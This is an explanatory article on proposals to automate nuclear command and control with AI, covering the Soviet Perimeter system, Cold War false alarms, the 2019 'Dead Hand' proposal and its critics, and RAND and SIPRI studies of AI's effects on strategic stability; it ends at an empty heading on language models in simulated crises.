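# Automating nuclear command and control with AI: the proposals and the objections

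## Nuclear command, false alarms and the Soviet Perimeter system

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, procedures and communication links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and give orders to its nuclear forces. Computers have done part of this work since the 1960s. They process radar and satellite signals, help plan missions and pass messages. The decision to launch has stayed with people, with the partial exception of Perimeter, a Soviet retaliation system that Western writers call the Dead Hand.

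Progress in artificial intelligence has reopened the question of how much of nuclear command should be automated. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States may need an AI system that detects a nuclear attack, chooses a response from options approved beforehand, and orders it. Debate about such ideas tends to conflate whether a machine may order a launch, whether it may carry out a decision that a leader made in advance, and whether it may shape what a leader believes about an attack when a person still gives the order. These questions are separate, because a state can forbid machines to order a launch and still let software shape the information its president acts on.

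### Detect, decide, direct

Lowther and McGiffin divide the work of NC3 into three steps: detect, decide and direct. Satellites and radars first have to detect missiles in flight, and command centres have to judge whether the signals are real. Leaders then decide whether and how to respond. Finally, the command system has to get a valid order to missile crews, submarines and bombers, some of which may already be under attack. All this has to happen within the flight time of the incoming weapons, which is about 30 minutes for a land-based intercontinental missile and about 15 for one fired from a submarine.

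The whole arrangement is meant to preserve a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, a 2020 report by Vincent Boulanin, Lora Saalman and colleagues for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), sets out the Cold War reasoning that if each side's forces can survive a first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage, starting a nuclear war makes no sense. Hardened silos, mobile launchers and submarines protect the weapons but not the people who give the order to use them. An attack meant to kill those people or cut them off is called a decapitation strike, and if it worked, a large surviving arsenal might go unused.

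Launch on warning is one way for a country to retaliate before an attack destroys its missiles or kills its leaders. The leaders order the launch when sensors indicate an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed. They must therefore give an irreversible order based on sensor data alone.

Boulanin and colleagues write that both superpowers developed such a posture. Pavel Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, gives a more detailed and different account of the Soviet side. Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it, partly because their radars would have seen the warheads too late. In peacetime, Soviet missiles were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If an alarm looked serious, the leadership could issue a "preliminary command" that opened the channels for an order. The General Staff, the highest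 Soviet military body, would then wait for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leaders could order a launch only after that confirmation, and they remained free not to. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has named reliable data on a missile launch as a possible ground for nuclear use, but Podvig doubts that the underlying procedure has changed much.

### The appeal of an automatic reply

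A threat of nuclear retaliation deters only if the other side believes it, but by the time a leader has to carry it out, it has already failed to deter. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, wrote that a president whose anger abates will see that revenge cannot undo the damage, and may prefer to make the best of a bad situation (reprinted in John Wohlstetter, *Herman Kahn*, 2010). An attacker might gamble on this, or try to kill the president first. Automatic retaliation removes both hopes because it does not depend on the president's resolve or survival.

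Kahn took the idea to its extreme in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), in a chapter that Air Force Magazine excerpted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). He imagined a device, costing perhaps $10 billion and buried thousands of feet underground, whose only function was to destroy all human life. A computer linked to hundreds of sensors would set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. The same book lists six qualities of a good deterrent, which Wohlstetter gives as frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident-prone and controllable. Apart from the risk of coding errors, Kahn thought the machine close to ideal for deterring a direct attack, but it was not controllable. He objected that if deterrence broke down, it would kill too many people, and would kill them "too automatically", with no chance for anyone to intervene. Only the second objection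 applies to a real system that automatically orders an ordinary missile force to launch, because such a launch would not end human life.

People who write about automated weapons now describe that decision by the person's role in it. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person authorises the action. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, it acts and nobody can step in. Kahn's machine is in the last group. The labels apply to one step at a time, so a warning network may classify a signal with nobody in the loop while a launch still needs a person's order.

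### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system is the closest thing to automatic nuclear retaliation in the public record. According to Boulanin and colleagues, it would pass launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker if three conditions were met: someone had switched the system on, a nuclear weapon had hit Soviet soil, and the communication link to the General Staff's war room was dead. If the link still worked, Perimeter would do nothing, since leaders who could order retaliation were presumably alive.

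The Soviets then developed a way to send a launch order to their missiles even after an attack had devastated the country. Bruce Blair (1993) described the system in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, drawing on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. In a crisis, the General Staff would send a "fail deadly" message containing part of the codes that unlock the missiles. This let a radio station act alone if it lost contact with the General Staff and detected nuclear explosions nearby. The station would then launch communications rockets, which would fly for about 30 minutes and broadcast the firing order directly to missiles in silos and on trucks, whatever had happened to the local crews. The Soviets rehearsed this on 13 November 1984, when a rocket launched from the Kapustin Yar test site relayed the order to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test range on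 the Kamchatka peninsula.

The disagreement over when Perimeter entered service is easier to settle. Boulanin and colleagues say that the Soviet Union deployed it in 1985, and a 2012 West Hawaii Today article about Valery Yarynich, the colonel who perfected the system, says it went on combat duty that year. Lowther and McGiffin place it "sometime in the late 1980s". Service from 1985 fits with a design from the 1970s and a full rehearsal in late 1984, so the later date is probably imprecise.

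It is harder to establish how automatic the system was. In a report on accidental nuclear war, RAND describes it as an automated system that permits a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders. Blair writes that a small team performed "certain mechanical procedures" and the rest ran by itself, which suggests that the crew had little discretion. Boulanin and colleagues write that the crew had the authority to launch. Podvig says that nobody outside knows how much freedom the crew had. Soviet documents show that officials in the 1980s discussed a mode that would issue the order automatically, but the idea lacked support among the leadership, and Podvig concludes that the system never operated that way. People therefore stayed in the chain, but it is unknown whether they could have assessed the situation and refused to launch. This matters because "human in the loop"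 can describe an officer who decides whether to launch or one who only follows a procedure.

Unlike Kahn's machine, Perimeter was also meant to make leaders less likely to fire on a doubtful warning. Leaders who fear that the next half hour will destroy them and their arsenal have a reason to fire on such a warning, but they can wait if they trust that retaliation will follow even after their deaths. Boulanin and colleagues report this as one aim of the system, and Yarynich said something close to it to the journalist Nicholas Thompson, in *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*: "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military." Yarynich helped to build Perimeter, so his testimony deserves some caution. But this aim would help to explain why Moscow kept the system secret until the end of the Cold War, since a secret system can reassure a country's own leaders but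 cannot deter an enemy. Soviet officials evidently saw that secrecy undermined deterrence, since the automatic mode that they discussed and dropped included a notice to the adversary when it came into force.

The United States did not build an equivalent because, according to Boulanin and colleagues, it feared a catastrophic malfunction. It did build the Emergency Rocket Communications System, whose rockets could send pre-recorded launch orders to nuclear forces if the normal links failed. This automated part of the "direct" step but not the decision to launch. The Americans relied more on people to guard against decapitation. Blair writes that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, military commanders had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Perimeter's conditions were almost the same, but the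 Soviets automated more of the process.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Perimeter would act only after an actual nuclear explosion. A system that acts on warning alone has no such check, and the warning systems of the period were sometimes badly wrong.

On 9 November 1979 American screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, notes that the pattern matched an all-out attack and appeared at four command centres at once, including those of the Pentagon and the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which ran the warning network. Bomber crews went to their planes, and at least ten fighters took off. The president's airborne command post also took off, without the president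 on board. Officers then checked the raw satellite and radar data, which showed no launches. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts that software simulating a Soviet attack for a computer test had somehow passed into the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure.

A failed 46-cent chip caused the false alarms of June 1980. NORAD's computers constantly sent other command centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, normally 000, to check the circuits. The chip put a 2 in place of some of the zeros. Podvig reconstructs the events almost minute by minute in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). At 2.25 a.m. on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200.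 Two minutes after the first reading, the duty controller sent crews to their aircraft to start the engines. At 2.28, NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything. The false numbers kept changing and spread to the Pentagon, where one display apparently showed 220 missiles that had already landed.

Nobody seems to have believed the screens by then, but the procedure continued. At 2.49 the Pentagon duty officer raised the alert to a Threat Assessment Conference, a call that brings in senior commanders, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. The conference ended at 2.57, half an hour after NORAD's first all-clear. Three days later the fault returned while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and Strategic Air Command again sent its crews out to start engines.

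One of these alarms reached Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that Brzezinski was woken by a call reporting 250 missiles, and that a second call reported 2,200. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to decide. A minute before he planned to ring Carter, he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive, following Gates, dated this to November 1979, while Daryl Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980.

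On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported five missiles on their way from the United States. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov and his team cross-checked the information they had but, according to Boulanin and colleagues, could not establish whether the alarm was false. Petrov reported it as false anyway, because he knew the system's technical limits and thought that nobody would start a war with only five missiles. If Podvig is right about the later stages of the Soviet procedure, a confirmed alarm could have led to a preliminary command, but the General Staff would still have waited for explosions, which never came. The popular account that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war leaves out these stages.

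The American officers had better evidence than Petrov did, because their sensors contradicted the display. A computer programmed to compare the sensor data with the display could perhaps have caught both errors. Petrov had to rely on his view of what a real attack would look like. He judged correctly, but the simulated attack of 1979, with its 1,400 missiles, would have looked real by the same standard.

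Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, warned the president to expect further false alerts but assured him that "human safeguards" would prevent any irretrievable step. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose objections the National Security Archive summarises, was less sure. He thought officers might have gone much further if a false alert had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Podvig questions the human safeguard itself in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, pointing out that operators with direct access to satellite and radar data still gave great weight to a screen of random numbers because their checklists told them to. He then asks the reader to imagine a sophisticated AI program's assessment in place of those numbers. A call to NORAD eventually settled the matter in 1980, but it might not do so if the people at NORAD did not know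 how the program had reached its answer.

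## The 2019 proposal for an automated American response, premise by premise

Podvig's imagined AI program would advise officers who could still telephone NORAD. Lowther and McGiffin considered a system that could act without the call. Both men taught nuclear command and control, and McGiffin had spent 17 years of his Air Force career in nuclear work. They thought that the planned modernisation of American NC3 would replace old equipment without giving leaders enough time to decide. Their argument has five steps:

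1. New weapons are shortening the warning of a nuclear attack. Soviet bombers of the 1950s needed hours to reach the United States. Ballistic missiles cut this to between 15 and 30 minutes, and a hypersonic cruise missile might leave six. Lowther and McGiffin call this attack-time compression.
2. American leaders may therefore be unable to detect an attack, decide on a response and direct their forces in time.
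3. If Russia or China concludes that the United States cannot respond in time, a first strike becomes more tempting.
4. There are three other ways out: a sturdier second-strike force, pre-emption, and putting the adversary under the same time pressure. All of them have grave costs.
5. The United States may therefore need to hand detection, decision and direction to an AI system.

At present the president chooses a response after receiving a warning. Under the proposal the president would choose beforehand, a change that Lowther described as "decide-detect-direct" in a reply to his critics, *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2019). If the president had approved one response to an attack on missile silos and another to an attack on cities, the machine would still have to determine whether there was an attack at all and, if so, which kind.

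Perimeter had a much narrower task than the proposed American system, which would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat, possibly while the missiles were still in flight and the president was still alive. Matt Field (2019) pointed out in *Strangelove redux*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that unlike Perimeter, such a system would not necessarily wait for a nuclear detonation.

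Lowther and McGiffin hedged the proposal heavily. They wrote that an AI system "may be necessary", that AI is "no panacea" and that its failures are numerous. They expected it to ease the time problem only "to a small degree". They said the choice of option was "not our primary concern", so long as the United States confronted the loss of decision time. Field still thought that they clearly favoured the AI option, and their title suggests it.

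### How much warning the new weapons leave

Lowther and McGiffin use the six-minute figure in two senses. They take it from Rich Moore, a RAND engineer, who was describing the time between a hypersonic cruise missile's launch and its impact. Later in the essay, they use it for the most time a president may have to make a decision. If the whole flight takes six minutes, the president has less than that, because sensors must first find the missile and officers must check the signal. The figure also assumes a launch from fairly close by. At five times the speed of sound, the speed given in the essay, a missile covers roughly 550 kilometres in six minutes, so it would have to come from a submarine, ship or aircraft near the American coast, or from a launcher just as close. In 2019, Lowther and McGiffin wrote that adversaries were still developing such missiles.

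Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, disputed the whole premise a month later in *Whither Skynet?* (2019). He examined the new Russian weapons one at a time. The Avangard is a glide vehicle that rides on a ballistic missile and then steers through the atmosphere, which makes it hard to intercept. But over a long path it is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, so leaders would have more time. They might not know where the vehicles would land, but they would probably know how many were coming.

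The Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross an ocean and destroy a port or a coastal city. It cannot reach Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, the headquarters of US Strategic Command, and O'Brien thinks it unlikely to get close enough to Washington to threaten the leadership. Cruise missiles from submarines off the coast could hit the capital with little warning, but that danger has existed for decades. O'Brien doubts it has grown since the Cold War, when dozens of submarines might have taken part in such an attack. He thinks Russia built the new weapons to get past American missile defences, as Vladimir Putin has said.

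The essay's argument is weak on the Avangard and the Poseidon, since neither cuts the time available to an inland command post. It is stronger on cruise missiles. Vulnerability to them is an old problem but can still be a serious one, and Lowther and McGiffin worry that an enemy would use hard-to-detect missiles to knock out parts of the command system before the main attack. But using AI to order a launch faster would do little about this, because a computer cannot respond to a missile that no sensor has picked up. Better software might find a faint track in noisy radar data, which would be a reason to use AI in early warning but would not settle who should give the launch order.

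Some opponents of automation accept that time is shrinking. The essay *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, which Reader Supported News reposted, opposes giving AI control of a launch but agrees that new technologies have narrowed the window for a decision. Lowther's reply did not address O'Brien's points about speed and range. He said he disagreed with people who saw no substantial threat, and cited a study by David Deptula, William LaPlante and Robert Haddick which found that the United States had neglected its command system. Neglect is a good reason to repair the system, but it is a different problem from a shorter flight time.

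### Whether retaliation depends on those minutes

Even if warning time has shrunk as much as Lowther and McGiffin fear, an attacker gains little if it expects retaliation, and the United States always has ballistic missile submarines at sea. O'Brien and Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies military innovation, both rely on these submarines in their arguments. Horowitz told Field that a country with a secure second strike can "probably absorb some of these variations in speed", because it can always retaliate later.

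Lowther and McGiffin concede that a sturdier second-strike force could deter an attack, but object that if deterrence failed, many Americans would die in the first strike, the leadership might die with them, and the arsenal and its communications would be damaged. The deaths are a weak reason to prefer automation, because a missile fired in retaliation does not stop the ones already on their way. A machine that fired within seconds would save few of the people under attack unless it destroyed weapons that the enemy had not yet launched. Like the submarines, it would protect Americans mainly by deterring an attack.

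The loss of the leadership is a better reason for automation, because a surviving submarine normally needs an order to fire. O'Brien suggests sending submarines out with a "Letter of Last Resort". British prime ministers write such letters for the commanders of their missile submarines, who open them if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the government. Like an automated system, the letter sets the response in advance, but a human crew carries it out and, because the submarine is hidden, can take time to make sure that the attack was real. O'Brien also suggests mobile command posts, spare communications, and a next presidential aircraft that can refuel in mid-air, which would give a president more hours in relative safety.

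None of these measures is among the essay's four options. Lowther and McGiffin's version of a stronger second strike is far more ambitious. The United States would put new missiles on roads and railways instead of in the existing silos, a radical change to a modernisation plan that they priced at $494 billion over ten years. Their version makes the option look more expensive than it need be. If the main fear is the death or isolation of the president, O'Brien's measures deal with it more directly than a new missile force would.

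Pre-emption would mean attacking first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike. Lowther and McGiffin call this "antithetical to American values" but think it might be better than the destruction of American society. It would also require a president to start a nuclear war before any enemy launch, based on a judgment about the enemy's intentions. The remaining option is to place American missiles near an adversary's borders or coasts, so that its leaders would face the same short warning and might agree to arms control. Lowther and McGiffin credit such pressure with producing the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. They admit that a single nuclear power, such as China, could block the plan by refusing to negotiate, and that a race for first-strike dominance would follow.

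Peter W. Singer, a strategist at the New America Foundation, told Motherboard that some of the essay's ideas were good, including more investment in reconnaissance, but that others "cross into bad science fictionland". The AI proposal alarmed him, but he did not think it was the essay's worst idea.

### What the machine would know in a crisis

O'Brien's objections to the AI system itself would hold even if the new weapons were as dangerous as the essay claims. A human leader in a nuclear crisis has to combine intelligence, reports from the country's own forces and estimates of damage at home. Before the crisis, an enemy has a strong incentive to feed false data to the sensors. Once fighting starts, attacks may destroy the sensors and the links that carry their data. O'Brien contrasts this with Go, the board game at which computers beat the best human players. Go players may hide their plans,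 but every stone is visible, whereas a nuclear command system might have no way to confirm that the forces shown in its data exist.

Lowther and McGiffin had brought up Go to make a different concession. A program can learn the game by playing it repeatedly, but nobody can learn nuclear war that way. They concluded that a narrow system, doing limited analysis by criteria that programmers set, would be easier to build than a general one that learns. A narrow system may be less likely to behave strangely, but it still depends on its inputs. Horowitz told Field that an early-warning algorithm would have to train entirely on simulated data, because no country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles. A simulation contains only the kinds of attack and fault that its designers have thought of, which might not include faults like the stray test program and the cheap chip that caused the failures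 of 1979 and 1980.

O'Brien says that humans would also struggle with false and missing data. He cites the Aleksandrovsk, a Soviet ship that American intelligence photographed in 1962, first loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the two sightings until January 1963, after the missile crisis had ended. Software that connected them in time could have warned American leaders, who were planning to bomb and invade the island. O'Brien would therefore use AI to help people decide, but leave the decision to them.

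Horowitz worried even about that arrangement because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Field describes an experiment in which pilots said they would not trust an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In a simulator they trusted it anyway, and afterwards they remembered supporting evidence that had never existed. Horowitz feared that a future officer in Petrov's position would not use his judgment, or that the system would have no such officer. Lowther and McGiffin's proposal would remove the officer.

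O'Brien's last objection is about responsibility. He quotes an IBM training document from the 1970s, which said that a computer "can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision. The essay's proposal partly meets this objection, because a president who approved the responses in advance would be answerable for them, as would the people who chose to install the system. But no person would have judged, at the time, that the attack was real. Whether advance approval counts as human control is a separate question that matters for the promises governments have since made.

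### Reactions and Lowther's reply

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's most senior official for AI, rejected the idea within weeks. He directed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and was speaking at an intelligence conference at Georgetown University in September 2019. Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019) reports that he had read the essay and that his "immediate answer" was "No. We do not." He called himself the strongest proponent of AI in the Defense Department but made an exception for nuclear command, partly because the technology was immature. His centre was not involved in modernising NC3.

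Shanahan's later argument, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), relies less on AI's immaturity. He expects AI to match or exceed human performance in more and more national security work, but still wants people to decide on a launch. He thinks the dangers of much faster nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits, and he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3.

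Boulanin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nuclear experts seemed to agree on keeping machine learning and autonomy out of nuclear command, even if the technology allowed it, and called the 2019 essay "a notable exception". They also noted that traditional rule-based programs would be enough to automate command further. AI becomes necessary only when the machine has to interpret an attack itself, which is the part of the proposal that worries critics most. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American arms-control organisation, likewise considers AI for automated retaliation "highly risky", though it sees relatively little risk in using AI to make communications more reliable.

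Lowther complained that critics had turned the essay into a straw man. He said he had chosen the title to attract readers and that AI was only one of four options. His complaint has some merit, since Boulanin and colleagues say that the authors "called on" the United States to build the system, which is stronger than what the essay said. Lowther also made three arguments. First, AI's limits in 2019 might not last, and progress since then has supported him on many tasks. Second, Russia and China might build such systems whatever Americans thought of them, which could force the United States to follow. Third, critics expected perfection from AI while accepting people who make mistakes under stress and in groups. He said the United States had avoided nuclear accidents through layers of safeguards, which an AI system would also need.

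The appeal to layers of checks is reasonable, but human checks would use up the minutes that automation is supposed to save. In June 1980, for example, officers took half an hour to stand down after NORAD's first all-clear. Automatic checks would be faster, but they would help only if they did not rely on the same faulty data or mistaken assumptions as the system they were checking.

The authors kept supporting the idea despite the criticism. In March 2024, War on the Rocks, the online magazine that carried the original exchange, published their article *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*.

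### The risk that automation adds and the risk it removes

Lowther's point about human error suggests that the two arrangements can be fairly compared by their risks. Automation makes a country safer only if it cuts the yearly chance of a real attack by more than it raises the yearly chance of a mistaken launch. The added risk is the number of serious false alarms a year multiplied by the chance that the machine fires on one.

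The numbers below are invented. Suppose a serious false alarm occurs once every five years, or 0.2 times a year, and the chance of a real attack without automation is 0.1% a year. Assume also that a mistaken launch would do as much harm as the attack it was meant to prevent, and that people never launch on a false alarm.

| Chance that the machine fires on a false alarm | Added risk per year | Cut in the risk of attack needed to break even |
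|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | Impossible: twice the whole risk |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | All of it |
| 0.1% | 0.02% | One fifth |

A machine that correctly dismissed 99 of every 100 false alarms would therefore make the country less safe, even if it ended all risk of attack. If it mistook only one false alarm in 1,000 for a real attack, it would have to prevent more than a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise occur to make the country safer.

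The assumption that people never launch by mistake favours human control. If people would fire on 0.5% of false alarms and the machine on 1%, the machine would add only 0.1% a year to the risk of a mistaken launch. The strongest case for Lowther's position is that, if it made fewer mistakes than people, the machine would lower that risk as well as deter attacks. People recognised the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, but so few successes cannot show whether their error rate is one in 50 or one in 5,000.

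Establishing the machine's error rate would be just as hard. To be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than one in 1,000, testers would need to see the machine judge about 3,000 false alarms in a row correctly. At one false alarm every five years, that would take 15,000 years. Testers would have to use simulated alarms instead, and the result would be only as reliable as the simulation, so Horowitz's objection about training data would apply here too.

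The size of the benefit is also uncertain, though some evidence now suggests that automatic threats affect people. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, surveyed more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. Respondents read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervenes. Some read that an automated system would carry out the threat, and others that people would remain in control. Members of the public were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe the automated threat. The politicians were nine points more likely to back down when the threat was automated, although on average they did not find it more believable.

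This supports the idea that automation can strengthen a threat, but people have good reason to doubt the threat in the survey, because Russia would be starting a nuclear war with a nuclear-armed alliance. A threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack on American soil is already more credible, so automation can add less. Schwartz and Horowitz advise NATO countries to strengthen their second-strike forces rather than automate a launch. They add that any government using such a system as a deterrent would struggle to convince its enemies that the system existed. It could hardly show them the code, in which they might find a weakness, and they would know that the government had a reason to bluff.

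## How AI could raise the risk of nuclear war without controlling launch

Governments cannot inspect each other's military software, so they have to guess what it can do. A wrong guess could be dangerous even if no country lets a machine order a launch. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a RAND study looking ahead to 2040, Geist and Lohn (2018) argue that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries believe it can do as on what it can actually do. They are concerned with strategic stability, which means that no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons.

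### The RAND workshops

RAND held three workshops in May and June 2017, each with 15 to 19 people, including AI researchers, nuclear specialists and government officials. The first group worked through imagined crises, such as Pakistan using small nuclear weapons to make an invading Indian army withdraw, and looked for uses of AI that the countries involved might want. The second group discussed whether AI could find an enemy's hidden missiles and whether it should advise leaders. In the third workshop, RAND asked policy officials how they would respond.

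Geist and Lohn concentrated on AI that outperforms people at many tasks but still makes mistakes. They paid little attention to futures in which AI stalled, because not much would change, or became superintelligent, because nuclear strategy would then be a minor concern. They sorted experts' views into three camps. "Complacents" thought that nuclear war was too complex, and the data too poor, for AI to make much difference. "Alarmists" thought that AI could upset the nuclear balance even if it barely worked, and some would keep algorithms out of every nuclear decision. "Subversionists" stressed how easily an enemy could trick an AI system, which could help or hurt stability. A country that can fool its rival's tracking software can trust its hidden missiles again, but one that thinks it can fool the rival's warning system may be tempted to attack.

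Workshops like these can identify ways a war might start, but they cannot show how likely each one is. The participants agreed that advanced AI could severely damage strategic stability, but they disagreed about how and why. Geist and Lohn also admit that the AI engineers who attended were probably more interested in safety than most of their colleagues, so the Complacents may have been under-represented. The case about tracking missiles has firmer support, because it also draws on a RAND model of what it would take to destroy them.

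### Why a country might fear for its hidden missiles

Russia and China rely heavily on truck-mounted missiles, which are hard to destroy because an attacker does not know where they are. AI could help find them by recognising launchers in images and combining data from many sensors. The attacker would still have to hit a moving target. If a launcher can drive in any direction, halving the weapon's flight time reduces the area the launcher could reach by three quarters.

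In RAND's model, an attacker would need three large submarine-launched warheads to be confident of destroying one launcher if the warheads took ten minutes to arrive. From close by, one or two nuclear cruise missiles would be enough. Even conventional weapons might work with a flight time of only a few minutes, which is especially worrying because a threat to use them is easier to believe than a nuclear threat.

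A country might see its rival moving missiles and drones towards its borders and believe that the rival's AI can track its launchers. It could disperse the launchers, but in a crisis that might look like preparation for an attack. It could plan to launch on warning, which would expose it to false alarms, or strike first, before it lost its missiles. The rival would also be under pressure, because it might have only minutes to destroy the launchers. These pressures could arise even if the tracking system didn't work, and Geist and Lohn think that a system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that does.

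Russian planning offers some evidence for this mechanism. According to Geist and Lohn, Russia worried about the safety of its mobile missiles and so reinvested in large silo-based ones, which it would have to launch during an attack. Podvig questions whether Russia has changed its launch procedure, which counts against the claim that it would have to launch the silo-based missiles during an attack. Russia's worry about its mobile missiles had a basis, since an American research project in the late 1980s tried to use AI to plan bomber attacks on Soviet mobile launchers.

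Even so, AI tracking threatens large arsenals much less than small ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each launcher and that each attempt is independent. If the defender has 100 launchers, about ten will survive, and the chance of destroying them all is about 1 in 38,000. If the defender has only ten, the attacker has a 35% chance of destroying them all. The attempts might not be independent, however, because one mistake, such as a predictable patrol route, could expose many launchers at once.

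Geist and Lohn suggest that countries could agree not to place weapons capable of attacking mobile launchers within a certain distance of each other's launchers. Inspectors could check where the weapons were without having to examine any software.

### Which side gains from AI

Boulanin and colleagues drew on a wider range of national views for their 2020 SIPRI report, holding workshops and other events in Stockholm, Beijing, Colombo, New York, Geneva and Seoul during a two-year project. They concluded that AI could strengthen or weaken stability, depending on who benefits. A weaker country may no longer trust its deterrent if a dominant rival uses AI to improve its nuclear forces, but both may become more secure if the weaker country uses AI to protect its own. The effects are harder to predict with several rivals. For example, Geist and Lohn note that American efforts to track a minor nuclear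 power's launchers also worry Russia and China.

Boulanin and colleagues expected nuclear forces to adopt AI slowly. In 2016, the American military was still using eight-inch floppy disks to coordinate nuclear operations. They also thought machine learning was a poor fit for command and control, because further automation did not require it and engineers and operators could not fully understand how it worked. They thought it would be more useful for protecting command networks against cyberattacks and jamming.

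They found it hard to imagine AI alone causing nuclear use, since political tension, poor communication and unclear signals would matter at least as much. The fear of losing hidden missiles fits this view, because it is most dangerous when a country already expects an attack. But AI could still be the deciding factor in whether a crisis with other causes leads to nuclear use.

Five years later, SIPRI turned to AI outside nuclear systems. Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025), in SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, distinguish three kinds of escalation:

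- **Deliberate:** a state means to escalate. It might use nuclear weapons first because it fears that autonomous conventional weapons are about to destroy them.
- **Inadvertent:** a state does not expect its action to cause escalation. A cyberattack on a satellite that supports both conventional and nuclear forces might look like an attack on the enemy's nuclear deterrent.
- **Accidental:** escalation follows from a mistaken or unauthorised action, such as a response to a malfunction.

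The war in Ukraine has already tested part of this argument. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar, and Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drones among the aerospace attacks that might justify nuclear use. Russia has not responded with nuclear weapons, so attacks on nuclear-related targets do not automatically lead to nuclear war. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and Russia might see the same attacks very differently if they came from the United States.

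Chernavskikh and Palayer expect the largest arsenals to remain fairly secure in the near term, but consider those of India, Pakistan and North Korea more exposed. They also think China is probably building up its nuclear arsenal partly because it fears increasingly autonomous American conventional weapons.

### AI as a trusted adviser

The second RAND case concerns a decision-support system, software that gathers, interprets or ranks information and options for a person who then decides. Geist and Lohn thought that by 2040 AI might play parts of military wargames better than any human. Commanders might then trust its advice in a real crisis, although success in a game would not prove that its advice about nuclear war was sound. The danger in this case is that the AI's own users overestimate it, rather than an enemy as in the tracking case.

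An enemy could exploit trust in an AI system by breaking into it, corrupting its training data, or feeding it misleading inputs once it was in service. The last method might not need any access to the software. Lohn and Geist (2018) point out in a companion article, *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, that painting a vehicle a certain way can make an AI system misidentify it in a photograph. In a crisis, an enemy might move its forces in a pattern that it expected the software to classify as harmless. If the enemy wrongly believed that the trick would work, it might attack a country that was ready to retaliate.

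Chernavskikh and Palayer add that software can influence a decision without recommending anything, through the facts it shows and how it words them. They trust AI more to predict where a missile will land than to infer what an enemy leader intends, yet a leader deciding whether to escalate needs to know both. They also think errors are most dangerous in countries that can launch within minutes, such as the United States and Russia. A country that stores its warheads away from its missiles has more time to discover a mistake.

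Automation bias makes such mistakes harder to catch, though training may help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that the military group had better-calibrated views of AI and was less prone to automation bias. According to the study, senior commanders' choices about how to use AI can also create risks. Training individual operators would not remove those risks.

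Geist and Lohn also describe how an AI adviser could make war less likely. It might eventually make fewer mistakes than human advisers, who also have no experience of nuclear war to learn from. Participants in their workshops expected the greatest danger just after a new capability appeared, before people understood its limits. More speculatively, a country could share its advisory software with its enemy, so that each knew what the other would regard as a reason to escalate. The enemy might then act as aggressively as it could without giving such a reason, or look for ways to fool the software. But Geist and Lohn argue that designers should assume an enemy will obtain the software anyway.

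### Language models in simulated crises

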